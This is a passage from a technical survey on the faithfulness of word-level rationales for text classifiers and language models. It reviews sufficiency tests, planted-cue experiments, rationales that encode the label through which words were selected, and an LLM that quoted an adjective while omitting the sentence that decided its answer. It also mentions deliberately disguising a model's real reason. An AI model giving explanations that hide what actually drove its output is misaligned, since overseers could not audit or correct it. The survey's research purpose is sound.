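They also tested how easy it is to find a rationale with a good sufficiency score. Their simplest method tried random sets of words, using up to about 1,000 model runs, and kept the best. On SNLI, it reached an average sufficiency of −0.015 with ordinary models, meaning the models were slightly more confident on the selected words than on the full text. LIME averaged 0.200 (lower is better). But with models trained on fragments, the random search got no better than 0.154, so much of its near-perfect score on this task had come from how ordinary models react to unfamiliar fragments.

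Sufficiency changed little on the other datasets, so the objection matters more for some tasks than for others. Comprehensiveness got worse on all of them, by up to 0.24. The random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so if someone tries enough combinations of words, one will probably preserve the answer, whether or not the model relied on those words in the full text.

Training on fragments produces a new model, so it can't explain an answer that an existing model has already given. Carter and colleagues used retraining for a different purpose in their work on images. They trained new classifiers only on the nearly blank pictures, so that these were normal inputs. The new classifiers again got about 92.5% right, compared with about 50% for classifiers trained on random pixels. This suggests that the selected pixels carry real information about the classes and that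 the first result was not just an odd reaction to unusual inputs. However, a classifier that had seen the full picture chose which pixels to keep, so the pattern of its choices may itself have revealed the answer.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* measured the sufficiency of human-marked rationales for four language models. Scores were similar whether the other words were deleted or masked, but they differed between models. For the same human-marked words, scores were mostly positive for BERT and negative overall for the newer ModernBERT, which was more confident without the surrounding text. A sufficiency score therefore depends heavily on how the rest of the text affects a particular model, and the study proposes renaming it "contextual impact".

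The study also found that the model often correctly classified texts with high scores, where the rationale alone was not enough. This is not very surprising, because the scores used the probability of the correct label, which can only fall a long way if it starts high. All four models had only 110 to 160 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

### Replacing the hidden words instead of removing them

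A researcher can replace the hidden words with other words instead of blanking them out. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three standards. Under the first, the answer must stay the same when a fixed mask replaces the hidden words. Under the second, it must stay the same with at least a chosen probability when random words replace them. Under the third, it must stay the same for every replacement value within a permitted range.

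The made-up classifier shows how much these standards differ. Suppose the rationale for "excellent cast, superb score" is "excellent", and the other three words are hidden.

- With a fixed mask, the answer stays positive.
- With random words, the answer stays positive unless one of the three is "not". If "not" comes up once in 10,000 draws, the chance of keeping the answer is 0.9999³, or about 99.97%. If it comes up once in 100 draws, the chance is 0.99³, or about 97%. A standard of 99% would accept "excellent" in the first case and reject it in the second.
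- If any words at all are allowed, "excellent" fails, because the text could become "excellent idea, not finished".

Under the last standard, only the whole text is a sufficient rationale, since "not" could turn up in any hidden position. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) notes that unlimited replacement can lead to this useless result with real models, so it guarantees only that the answer stays the same under every "reasonable" replacement.

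Bassan and colleagues trained models to give a prediction and a sufficient rationale together. On movie reviews, the rationales averaged 29% of the text when the hidden words were replaced with masks and 50% when they were replaced with random words. On SNLI, the figures were 39% and 54%. The rationales passed their own sufficiency tests in 95% to 98% of cases, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point. If about half of a review must be kept for the answer to stay the same under random replacement, showing only 10% of the words leaves out many that could have changed the answer.

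An older method, Anchors, found much shorter rationales for ordinary models, about 1% of a movie review. These rationales preserved the model's answer in 89% of cases when random words replaced the rest of the review, but in only 40% when masks did. So random words are not always the harder test, and calling a rationale "sufficient" means little unless we know what replaced the hidden words.

Some researchers go further and prove that no permitted replacement changes the answer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a program called a neural network verifier to test, input by input, whether the rationale could be smaller. The process stops when removing any single input from the rationale would break the guarantee. The result is minimal in that sense, but a smaller rationale may exist. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates this difference with two explanations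 of the same prediction. Suppose a rule accepts any text that contains either "excellent" or both "cheap" and "sturdy". For a text with all three words, "cheap" and "sturdy" form a minimal rationale because neither is enough alone, but "excellent" is a shorter one.

Finding the smallest rationale is hard. A text of 25 words has more than 33 million possible selections of words. Bassan and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even with a simple fixed mask, so no known method stays fast for every network and text as the texts get longer. Finding a rationale reasonably close to the smallest size is also hard in the worst case.

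A proof can establish that a few words are sufficient for the model's answer in every text within the permitted range, but it does not show that those words caused the answer. If the range left out texts containing "not", a verifier could prove that "excellent" is sufficient and that "superb" is too.

### Planting the cause in advance

None of these tests can check an explanation against the true reason for a model's answer, because with a real model nobody knows that reason. Zhou and colleagues got around this by deciding the reason themselves. They labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative at random, so the labels had no link to what the reviewers thought. Then they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labeled positive, and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model that ignored these articles would be right about half the time. The trained models were right more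 than 97% of the time, so they must have used the articles.

The random labels are essential because a model may not use a planted cue if the original evidence still predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who gave pictures of dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that an accurate model must rely on the background. A model trained on those pictures was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both.

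Attention weights did badly on the beer reviews. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than if the model had spread its attention evenly. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%. Select-then-predict models did much better, picking articles about as well as possible at nearly every rationale length.

In a harder version of the test, Zhou and colleagues made the articles match the label in only one half of each review. The articles in the other half were decoys, all "a" or all "the" at random, so they gave no information about the label. The select-then-predict models still chose almost only articles, but they included decoys and missed some of the informative articles. These errors were worse in models trained with Lei and colleagues' trial-and-error method. The predictor in a select-then-predict model can use only the words in the rationale,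 but some of those words can have no influence on the answer.

Explanation methods also had trouble with absent cues. In a parallel experiment with photographs of birds, Zhou and colleagues planted marks such as a watermark in the pictures of one class only. A classifier can then recognise the other class by the missing watermark. The explanation methods often pointed to the right area when the watermark was there, but did so less well when it was missing. Highlighting words in a review has a similar limit, because it can't mark a word the review doesn't contain, such as "not".

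Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method with a planted cause before using it on a real model. A method that fails to find the planted cause is unreliable for that kind of cue. Finding it is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because an accidental cue in real data may be subtler than a planted one, such as making every article in a review "the".

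## Can the choice of words hide what decided the prediction?

In select-then-predict models, words outside the rationale cannot affect the predictor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion", and *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the design's unique advantage.

The guarantee holds as long as the selection stays fixed. Suppose the selector passes "handle came off" from the kettle review to the predictor, which answers "negative". If we change "beautiful" to "ugly" in the review but pass on the same three words, the predictor receives the same input and gives the same answer. In normal use, however, the selector runs again on the changed review and may choose different words, which may change the answer. The word "beautiful" can therefore affect the prediction through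 the selector, even though the predictor never receives it.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show that a system can fully satisfy the guarantee with an uninformative rationale. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and makes a prediction. A selector then passes on the first word if that prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A predictor learns to output "positive" when it receives one word and "negative" when it receives two. For the kettle review, it would receive "The kettle" and output "negative". This system can be as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but those two words reveal nothing about why the review is negative.

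Zheng and colleagues conclude that we can understand a rationale only as well as we understand the selector that chose it. They compare a rationale to the numbers inside an image classifier, where the early layers condense a picture into a set of numbers and the last layer uses only those numbers. Researchers rarely present the numbers as an explanation, because nobody understands how the early layers produced them. A rationale looks different because it consists of readable words, but an equally opaque network may have chosen them.

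Designers of these models have sometimes acknowledged this limit. The FRESH system from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* trains one classifier on full texts, uses it to score the words, and gives the best-scoring words to a second classifier trained only on such extracts. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. The paper claims only that the rationale is faithful to the second. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, add that this guarantee does not ensure a plausible explanation, as "The kettle" illustrates.

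### A label carried by the pattern of selection

Jacovi and Goldberg described two ways in which a select-then-predict model can satisfy the guarantee and still mislead. They call one a Trojan explanation, which carries information in a way its users would not expect. For example, the selector might pass on words from the beginning of the text for one class and from the end for the other, or many words for one and few for the other, or commas for one and full stops for the other. It might even pass on nothing useful for one class, so that the predictor chooses that class by default.

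Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real models leave such traces. They replaced each selection made by a trained model with a row of ones and zeros showing which word positions the selector had chosen, but not the words themselves. They then trained another network to predict the model's decision from that row.

On IMDB, a collection of positive and negative movie reviews, the pattern alone predicted the decisions of a model of Lei and colleagues' design 69.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. On news articles with four possible topics, the figure was 41.4% against 25%. On medical articles with three possible answers, the pattern did about as well as chance (33.45% against 33.33%). For FRESH, which trains its two classifiers separately, the pattern predicted decisions less often on IMDB (54.2%) but more often on the medical articles (38.9%).

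Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict the decisions from the rationale's length and the number of commas, full stops, brackets and capital letters in it. For the same model on IMDB, these counts gave 57.8%, whereas counts from the full reviews gave 51.2%. Selecting the rationale had made the punctuation more informative than it was in the full review.

They cautioned that although another network could read the decision from the pattern, the model's own predictor may not have done so. The result shows only that nothing in the design prevents it. A selector that picks only genuine evidence could also produce this result. The pattern reveals the review's length and the positions of the selected words, which would help indicate the decision if negative reviews tend to be longer or to state their opinion later.

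### Deciding on one word and passing on another

The other failure, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the dominant selector, can produce explanations that look reasonable, while Trojan explanations tend to look strange. They illustrate it with a made-up review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies the review as negative and gives "disappointed" as the rationale. But the selector reacted to "Iran", which in this example is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed" is. If the film had been about Hawaii, the model would have classified the review as positive.

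Jacovi and Goldberg suppose that the selector passes on the weaker word because it learned to imitate rationales marked by people, who avoid giving a country's name as their reason for disliking a film. The predictor then learns to treat the weaker word as strong evidence. For example, if 100 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative, while the rest contain phrases like "not disappointed", the word alone indicates a 60% chance that a review is negative. But if the selector passes it on only from the 60 negative reviews, the predictor always receives it with a negative label and learns to predict "negative" with certainty.

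Users who see "disappointed" will think that the model overrated one gloomy word. They can't learn from the rationale that "Iran" played a role, so they can't dispute it. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a long, mixed review of a book holder, from which a model selects only the word "nice". Someone who thinks the holder's sturdiness should not have counted can't tell from the rationale whether it did.

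Such a model makes a hidden first prediction, selects words, and then predicts again from those words. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have the model predict openly from the full text and select supporting words afterwards. The Iran example shows that this hidden step can happen, but doesn't show how often it does. Someone could also exploit this deliberately to make a model that relies on an unacceptable reason appear to rely on an acceptable one.

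### Why training can favour these shortcuts

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that the usual way of training can make such shortcuts the best solution. Their results concern methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalise the selector for every input it passes on, such as a word, a pixel or a measurement.

Their first lemma assumes that the full input determines the label and that there are at least as many input features as classes. Under these conditions, the training objective is optimal when the selector passes on at most one feature per example. The selector can work out the class by itself and reserve one position for each class. In the kettle review, it could pass on the word in position 1 for "positive" and the word in position 2 for "negative". The predictor needs only the word's position, which it can see when the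 other words are blanks.

Under the penalties that Lei and colleagues used for beer reviews, selecting a single word in the middle of a text adds a penalty of 5λ₁, and selecting the phrase "handle came off" adds 7λ₁. If both lead to a perfect prediction, the arbitrary single word has the lower total penalty.

When the input leaves the label uncertain, the selector can also encode that uncertainty, because each pattern of selected words can stand for a different probability.

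Because a lemma about the best possible solution doesn't prove that real training reaches it, Jethani and colleagues tested an existing method, L2X, on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They let its selector pass only one of each picture's 784 pixels to the predictor. The predictor still recognised 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole picture. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

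Jethani and colleagues confirmed this with their own test, EVAL-X, which trains a separate model on pictures where each pixel is hidden at random with probability one half. Because the hiding has nothing to do with the digit, this model can't learn a code from the positions and can learn only how much the visible pixels themselves reveal. Given the single pixels that L2X had selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, hardly better than guessing. For another method, INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random selections as EVAL-X does. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

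Their second lemma concerns control-flow inputs, which they illustrate with patients who have chest pain. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on either the heart images or the X-ray. The predictor can tell which case applies from what it receives, so the best solution under the training objective leaves out the troponin value, which would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. A doctor would see a heart image as the explanation, with no sign that a blood test had made the image relevant.

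The lemma applies when the label depends on the inputs like a decision tree, with a different set of inputs at the end of each branch. Jethani and colleagues built three artificial datasets of this kind, where each example had eleven numbers and the eleventh determined which of the others set the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time. Three methods that trained the selector and predictor together selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and the dataset. According to the lemma, they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attributed the cases where they did to incomplete training or to a limit that allowed more inputs than necessary.

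These omissions were not apparent from accuracy. On one of the datasets, INVASE was right 71.3% of the time and REAL-X 70.1%, although INVASE selected the decisive number in only 41% of cases. But 10.7% of the inputs REAL-X selected on that dataset were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

In a further experiment, two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. The radiologists noticed when a method had picked parts of the X-ray that could not support a diagnosis. They would find the troponin case much harder, because a heart image is a sensible thing to show for a patient with chest pain.

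### What counts as encoding

These failures have something in common. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned it into a definition. An explanation gives its viewer information in two ways: through the words it contains, and through the fact that the method chose those words and not others. The explanation method is encoding if, for some of its explanations, the choice adds information about the label:

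p(label | these words, and the method chose them) ≠ p(label | these words)

The label can be the correct answer in the data or a model's answer. The right-hand side covers every text that contains the words, whether or not the method would have selected them there.

Puli and colleagues work through an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation method looks at c, then shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0.

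Suppose the display shows "a = 1". Anyone who knows how the method works can conclude that c is 1, and therefore that the label is 1 with a probability of 0.9. But how much does the value of a support by itself? In half of all cases where a is 1, coin c is also 1 and the label follows a. In the other half the label follows b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. So

p(label = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

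The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 comes entirely from the choice of coin. The choice depended on c, and the display never shows c.

Leaving out coin c can also make the explanation baffling. Let a be 0 and b be 1. If c is 1, the display shows "a = 0" and the label is probably 0. If we turn over only c, the display changes to "b = 1" and the label is probably 1. A viewer who knows a and b sees that neither has changed but cannot find out what did.

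Showing c along with the relevant coin removes the problem, because the values "a = 1, c = 1" support a probability of 0.9 on their own. Puli and colleagues describe explanations that do not encode as "what you see is what you get", because they contain all the informative inputs that influenced the selection. But such explanations can still be bad. A method that always shows coin a never encodes, since its choice never varies, but it shows the wrong coin half the time.

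The definition also covers the earlier cases. The pixel's position in the digit experiment revealed much more than its brightness, and the selection of "disappointed" revealed more than the word itself. Encoding can also occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues build a small attention-based model and show that picking the input with the highest attention weight gives an encoding explanation.

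However, nobody can recognise encoding from a single explanation. The explanation "a = 1" looks the same whether the method chose a because of c or always shows a. Detecting encoding requires many examples and a record of what the method selected in each.

### Which tests detect encoding?

Many tests of explanations measure only how well a model can predict the label, so encoding can give an explanation a misleadingly good score. Puli and colleagues examined three existing tests and added their own.

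- ROAR hides the selected inputs, trains a new model on what is left, and gives the explanation a good score if that model predicts badly.
- FRESH, in this comparison, is the same test with the selected inputs deleted instead of masked. (The original FRESH is the select-then-predict model described above, where the second classifier works on the selected words.)
- EVAL-X estimates how much the values of the selected inputs reveal about the label. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better.
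- STRIPE-X, the new test, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for encoding. The penalty is a weight times the information that the label and the choice carry about each other once we know the values shown. It is zero only when the explanation does not encode.

The table applies these definitions to the coins. For STRIPE-X, it uses the weight of 20 from the experiments of Puli and colleagues.

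| What the method shows | Encoding? | ROAR and FRESH | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that matters, and c | no | best possible score | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that matters | yes | best possible score | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always coin a | no | lower score | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always coin c | no | lower score | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR and FRESH give the encoding explanation the highest score. Coin c is informative only in combination with the coin it points to. Once that coin is removed, the other two don't help predict the label, so ROAR doesn't detect that the explanation left out evidence.

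EVAL-X does better, because its highest score goes to the explanation that includes c. Puli and colleagues proved that, in general, an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if an explanation can include only one coin, the one that encodes scores −0.44, higher than the alternatives that don't encode, which score −0.61 and −0.69. Someone who uses EVAL-X to choose among very short explanations can therefore end up with one that encodes.

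This weakness affected REAL-X, the method that had always found the decisive number in the earlier experiments. When Puli and colleagues limited it to selecting a single input, it produced the same kind of encoding as in the coin example in at least 80% of cases in an artificial task. It did so for every picture in a second task, where a patch of colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. A strict limit on length can exclude the control-flow input from the explanation even when the training method rules out a private code between selector and predictor.

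STRIPE-X ranks every explanation that does not encode above every one that does, provided the weight is large enough. The proof assumes that we know the true probabilities, but in practice the test has to estimate them with trained models, and errors in those estimates can make the scores wrong. If the weight is large, a small error may give a sound explanation a low score, but if it is small, an encoding explanation may pass. Because the ranking puts the absence of encoding above everything else, a display that always shows the uninformative coin c ranks above one that always shows the coin that matters.

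### Rationales written by a language model

Puli and colleagues then used STRIPE-X on the language model Llama 3, which chose its own rationales. They generated short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In other reviews, the second sentence was an instruction to swap the adjectives, so that "resplendent" described the movie. The second sentence is a control-flow input because it determines which adjective describes the movie.

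The model had to predict whether the reviewer liked the film and pick out the important words. The instructions explicitly called for all the words it had based its selection on. For the review with "That is it", it picked only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it picked only "resplendent".

In over 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that described the film and left out the second sentence, even though its choice of adjective depended on that sentence. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest score an explanation without encoding could get on this task. A reader who saw only "resplendent" would think the adjective had decided the prediction.

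The reviews followed two fixed templates, the score covered only the model's five most common selections, and newer models may respond better to the same instructions. Still, the result doesn't depend on a theory of how the model works internally, because the outputs show that the second sentence changed which word the model quoted and that the quotation left that sentence out.

Ordinary scoring methods can have a related fault. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that LIME, Shapley methods and many others score words for one particular class. Words that count against the class get low scores and drop out of the extract, which makes the class look more likely than it is. In their example, a hospital discharge note says a patient "denies chest pain". A reader of the full note might put the chance of readmission at 55%, but without "denies" it could look like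 80%. If the method scores words for the correct class, its choice of words leaks the correct answer, and a short extract can then predict the label better than the full text. If it scores them for the class the model predicted, it can't leak the correct answer on average, but it can still make the prediction look too certain.

### How selection creates false correlations

In the cases so far, the selector used real information from the text, but its choice of words hid where that information came from. Training can also go wrong by producing a selector that chooses words for no good reason.

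*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains how a poor selection can become fixed during training. For example, each text might have two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector happens to start by passing on only the second, the predictor learns to interpret only the second. In the paper's illustrative table, the loss is 1 if both parts have settled on the better sentence, 2 if both have settled on the worse one, and 10 if the selector switches to the better sentence while the predictor has learned to interpret only the worse one. Training lowers the loss step by step, so the selector stays with the worse sentence.

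In that example the worse sentence still contains some evidence. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selected words may contain none. In one of their examples, a select-then-predict model selected a single full stop from a beer review and still correctly predicted the review's positive rating for appearance.

The selector can create a correlation between full stops and positive reviews that doesn't exist in the dataset. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, all containing both full stops and commas, so that neither mark is related to the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. A full stop in the extracts then goes with a positive label 60% of the time. The predictor learns this slight tendency,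 which lowers the loss when the selector picks full stops from positive reviews and commas from negative ones. The selector therefore does so more often, which strengthens the tendency until the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review.

This is a pure case of encoding as Puli and colleagues define it. The full stop alone supports "positive" at 50%, and the rest of the support comes from the fact that the selector chose it. Cleaning the training data would remove the misleading connection with the shop's name in the kettle review, because that connection was already in the data, but it would not remove the connection between the selector's choice and the prediction.

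Liu and colleagues offer two experiments as evidence. In the first, the selector picked about 10% of each beer review at random, and a predictor trained on these fragments to predict the aroma rating. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they conclude that the fragments held little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

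Two problems make this experiment less conclusive. The predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training examples, as large networks can do with almost any data. The 58% may also understate the evidence in the scraps because, as Hase and colleagues argued, a model trained on full reviews can perform poorly on scraps.

The second experiment tests the worry more directly. Liu and colleagues trained an additional selector, the attacker, to pick words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and make the predictor answer "positive". The attacker succeeded very often against ordinary models. After Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the success rate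 fell to around 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

Many negative reviews contain some praise, so the attacker may sometimes have succeeded with real evidence for the other side. But the retrained models also matched the words that people had marked more closely, with agreement rising by 0.9 to 9 points on a 100-point scale in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. This supports the idea that ordinary training had led the selector towards irrelevant words, although the smallest gains mean little when they come from single training runs.

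Even a selector that finds genuine evidence may leave some of it out. *Breaking Free from MMI* points out that once the selected words are enough for the right prediction, adding more hardly lowers the prediction loss. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already observed that such models typically don't control what information is left out, and proposed training them not to omit evidence. Zheng and colleagues object that a fuller rationale would not rule out a hidden code. The selector could include all the relevant words plus a small signal, and the predictor could use only the signal. The signal would also be harder to spot in a fuller rationale.

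### Can people learn how a selector chooses?

If a rationale is only as understandable as its selector, it would help if people could learn to predict the selector's choices. Zheng and colleagues tested this with two select-then-predict models that rated movie-review sentences on a five-point scale. They replaced one word at a time with another that fitted the sentence and kept its meaning, such as "writer" with "author", and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. People checked 100 of the replacements and found that 91 preserved the sentiment. In all 91, the original rationale still supported the prediction, so there was no obvious reason for the selector to choose different words.

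The rationale nevertheless changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. Most changes affected a single word. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes were not at the replaced word, and they were often five or more words away from it. That model was also more accurate, at 47.3% against 43.3%.

If several words are each enough for the prediction, a selector may switch between them harmlessly, so unstable selections don't prove that a model encodes its answer. But the instability makes it harder to work out a selector's rule from examples. Zheng and colleagues showed ten real selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, then gave them pairs of nearly identical sentences and asked them to match each rationale to its sentence. Some students looked for clues in grammar or unusual words, and others admitted to "lots of guessing". They matched 45 of 80 pairs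 correctly, while guessing alone would give about 40.

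## Do quotations chosen by a language model show what it relied on?

A chatbot can explain its answer without a separate selector or scoring method. After it labels the kettle review negative, the user can ask which words mattered most, and it might reply "handle came off". Such a rationale can be a list of important words, a quoted passage, or citations that link an answer to numbered sources.

A language model generates the rationale in the same way as the answer, one word-piece at a time, and no step measures how much the chosen words affected the answer. Asking for the rationale first doesn't solve this, because a language model that has just listed "handle came off" still has the whole review as input when it generates "negative". In a select-then-predict model, by contrast, the predictor receives only the chosen words. In the Llama 3 experiment by Puli and colleagues, for example, the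 language model quoted an adjective but left out the sentence that had determined which adjective mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation may itself change the answer.

### Accurate, relevant and used

Whether a quotation is accurate, whether it supports the answer, and whether the model used it are separate questions. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" because it learned this in training. Quoting "Berlin has the best night-life" from one of its sources would be accurate but would not support the answer. Quoting "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from another source would be accurate and would support the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without that source. The reader can't tell whether the answer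 came from the source or from training, because the output looks the same either way.

Accuracy is the easiest to test, because software can search the text for the quoted words. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, did this for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 300 texts from each of five datasets. On three datasets, less than 5% of the models' responses contained no exact quotation. The failure rate was higher on long scientific articles about medical treatments, at 40.3% for the Turbo version of GPT-4 and 25.0% for Gemini. The test was lenient, since a response passed if it contained one exact quotation, even if the others were wrong. Both models are old, so current failure rates may be quite different.

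To test whether quotations support a model's answers, Elbakian and Carton compared them with evidence that people had marked. When GPT-4 correctly judged whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack, its quotations scored 0.85 for agreement with the human evidence, where 1 is perfect. When it was wrong, they scored 0.15. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, because annotators marked words only in comments that were attacks, so any quotation from a harmless comment counted as a mismatch. On a reading comprehension task, GPT-4's quotations scored 0.71 when its answer was right and 0.59 when it was wrong, while Gemini's scored 0.67 in both cases.

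A quotation can help a reader catch a mistake even if the model did not use it. In an invented example from Elbakian and Carton, a moderation system decides to remove a comment that praises a restaurant's barbecue with a mild swear word. An explanation in the model's own words describes the swear word as a personal attack, which sounds reasonable to anyone who hasn't read the comment. A quotation of the whole sentence shows that the comment is about barbecue. A quotation of only the swear word would have hidden the mistake by leaving out that context.

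### Masking the words that a model names

Whether the model used the words is harder to test. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used a test that needs no access to the model's internal numbers:

1. Ask the model to classify a text.
2. Ask it to list the words without which it could not decide.
3. Replace those words with a marker for missing text.
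4. Ask for a classification again in a new session, where the earlier conversation can't influence the answer, and allow "unknown" as a reply.

If the model gives the same classification after the words it listed are removed, the list fails the test. Madsen and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models across four tasks and found no consistent pattern. For the largest Llama 2 model, lists of important words passed on two of the tasks but not on movie reviews.

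This test is a yes-or-no version of comprehensiveness and has the same weakness. A correct list can fail it if the remaining words are enough to produce the same answer.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two sizes of Tulu-2, an older open model, to name the most important word. Masking that word changed the prediction in only 12% to 25% of cases across three tasks. On a sentiment task, they also masked every word in turn and picked the one that lowered the model's probability most. Masking this word changed 34% of the smaller model's predictions and 30% of the larger one's, compared with 12% and 13% for the words the models had named. Most predictions therefore did not depend on a single word, but the models also often failed to name the most influential one.

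Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) got a more favourable result in an early study of ChatGPT, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* They asked it to give every word in a movie-review sentence an importance score from −1 to 1. In "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education" and 0.5 to "rare". On tests of faithfulness, its scores did about as well as those from LIME and from a method that deletes one word at a time, though the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suspected the tests were unsuitable, because ChatGPT's predictions were too coarse to show the effect of a single word.

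### Are prompted rationales less faithful than word scores?

Two studies compared the words language models name when asked for a rationale with the words scoring methods pick, and they came to different conclusions. Fayyaz and colleagues found the models' words less faithful. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, found the models' words about equally faithful and closer to what people would choose.

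Fayyaz and colleagues initially found that Llama-2-7B answered "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, for more than 80% of sentence pairs such as the one about five or ten children playing. Masking the entire text changed none of its predictions, so no choice of words could have passed the masking test. The researchers therefore trained three open models further on each task. They also asked each model for as many words as human annotators had marked and took the same number from the scoring methods. The table shows how often masking the chosen words changed the retrained models' predictions on the sentence pairs.

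| Words masked | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Highest scores from a gradient method | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Picked at random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

Two of the three models did worse than random selection, partly because they did not always follow the instructions. They sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask. For all three models, the gradient method also did better than prompting on the other two tasks, though by smaller margins.

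The extra training may have made the models worse at explaining their predictions. On the sentence pairs, agreement between the words Llama-3-8B named and the words people marked fell from 43 to 30 on a 100-point scale after training. On short medical biographies, which the model already classified well before training, masking the words it named changed 36.9% of its predictions, while masking the words chosen by the gradient method changed 28.8%. After training, the gradient method did better, with 18.8% against the model's 16.1%. The other two models did worse than the gradient method on this task both before and after training.

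Brandl and Eberle tested four open models, without extra training, on movie-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and on news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. They compared the words the models chose with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces an output back through the network to the input words. On English movie reviews, three of the four models agreed moderately well with human annotators, scoring 0.53 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LRP scored close to 0. On the news articles, the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. The models needed a length limit, because without one they returned about 80% of the words in a movie-review sentence, while people marked about 30%.

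Masking the words chosen by people, models or LRP lowered the model's probability for its answer by similar amounts. But LRP was a weak baseline here because it typically gave its highest scores to words in the instructions, such as the question itself, so the words it picked from the text had little effect.

The studies differ in other ways too. Brandl and Eberle tested only texts that the model had classified correctly and measured changes in probability, while Fayyaz and colleagues included misclassified texts and counted changed predictions. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which explains the disagreement. The stronger comparison method and the extra training in Fayyaz and colleagues' study seem the most likely causes.

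Both studies found that words marked by people did at least as well in the masking test as words named by the model (in Fayyaz and colleagues' study, after the extra training). The annotators knew nothing about how the models worked, so if the models could report what had influenced them, their lists should have done better. These results suggest that the models mostly listed words a person would consider important. Such a list will be right when the model relies on ordinary evidence like "handle came off", but it will probably miss an accidental cue like the shop's name.

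### Citations for an answer reached in another way

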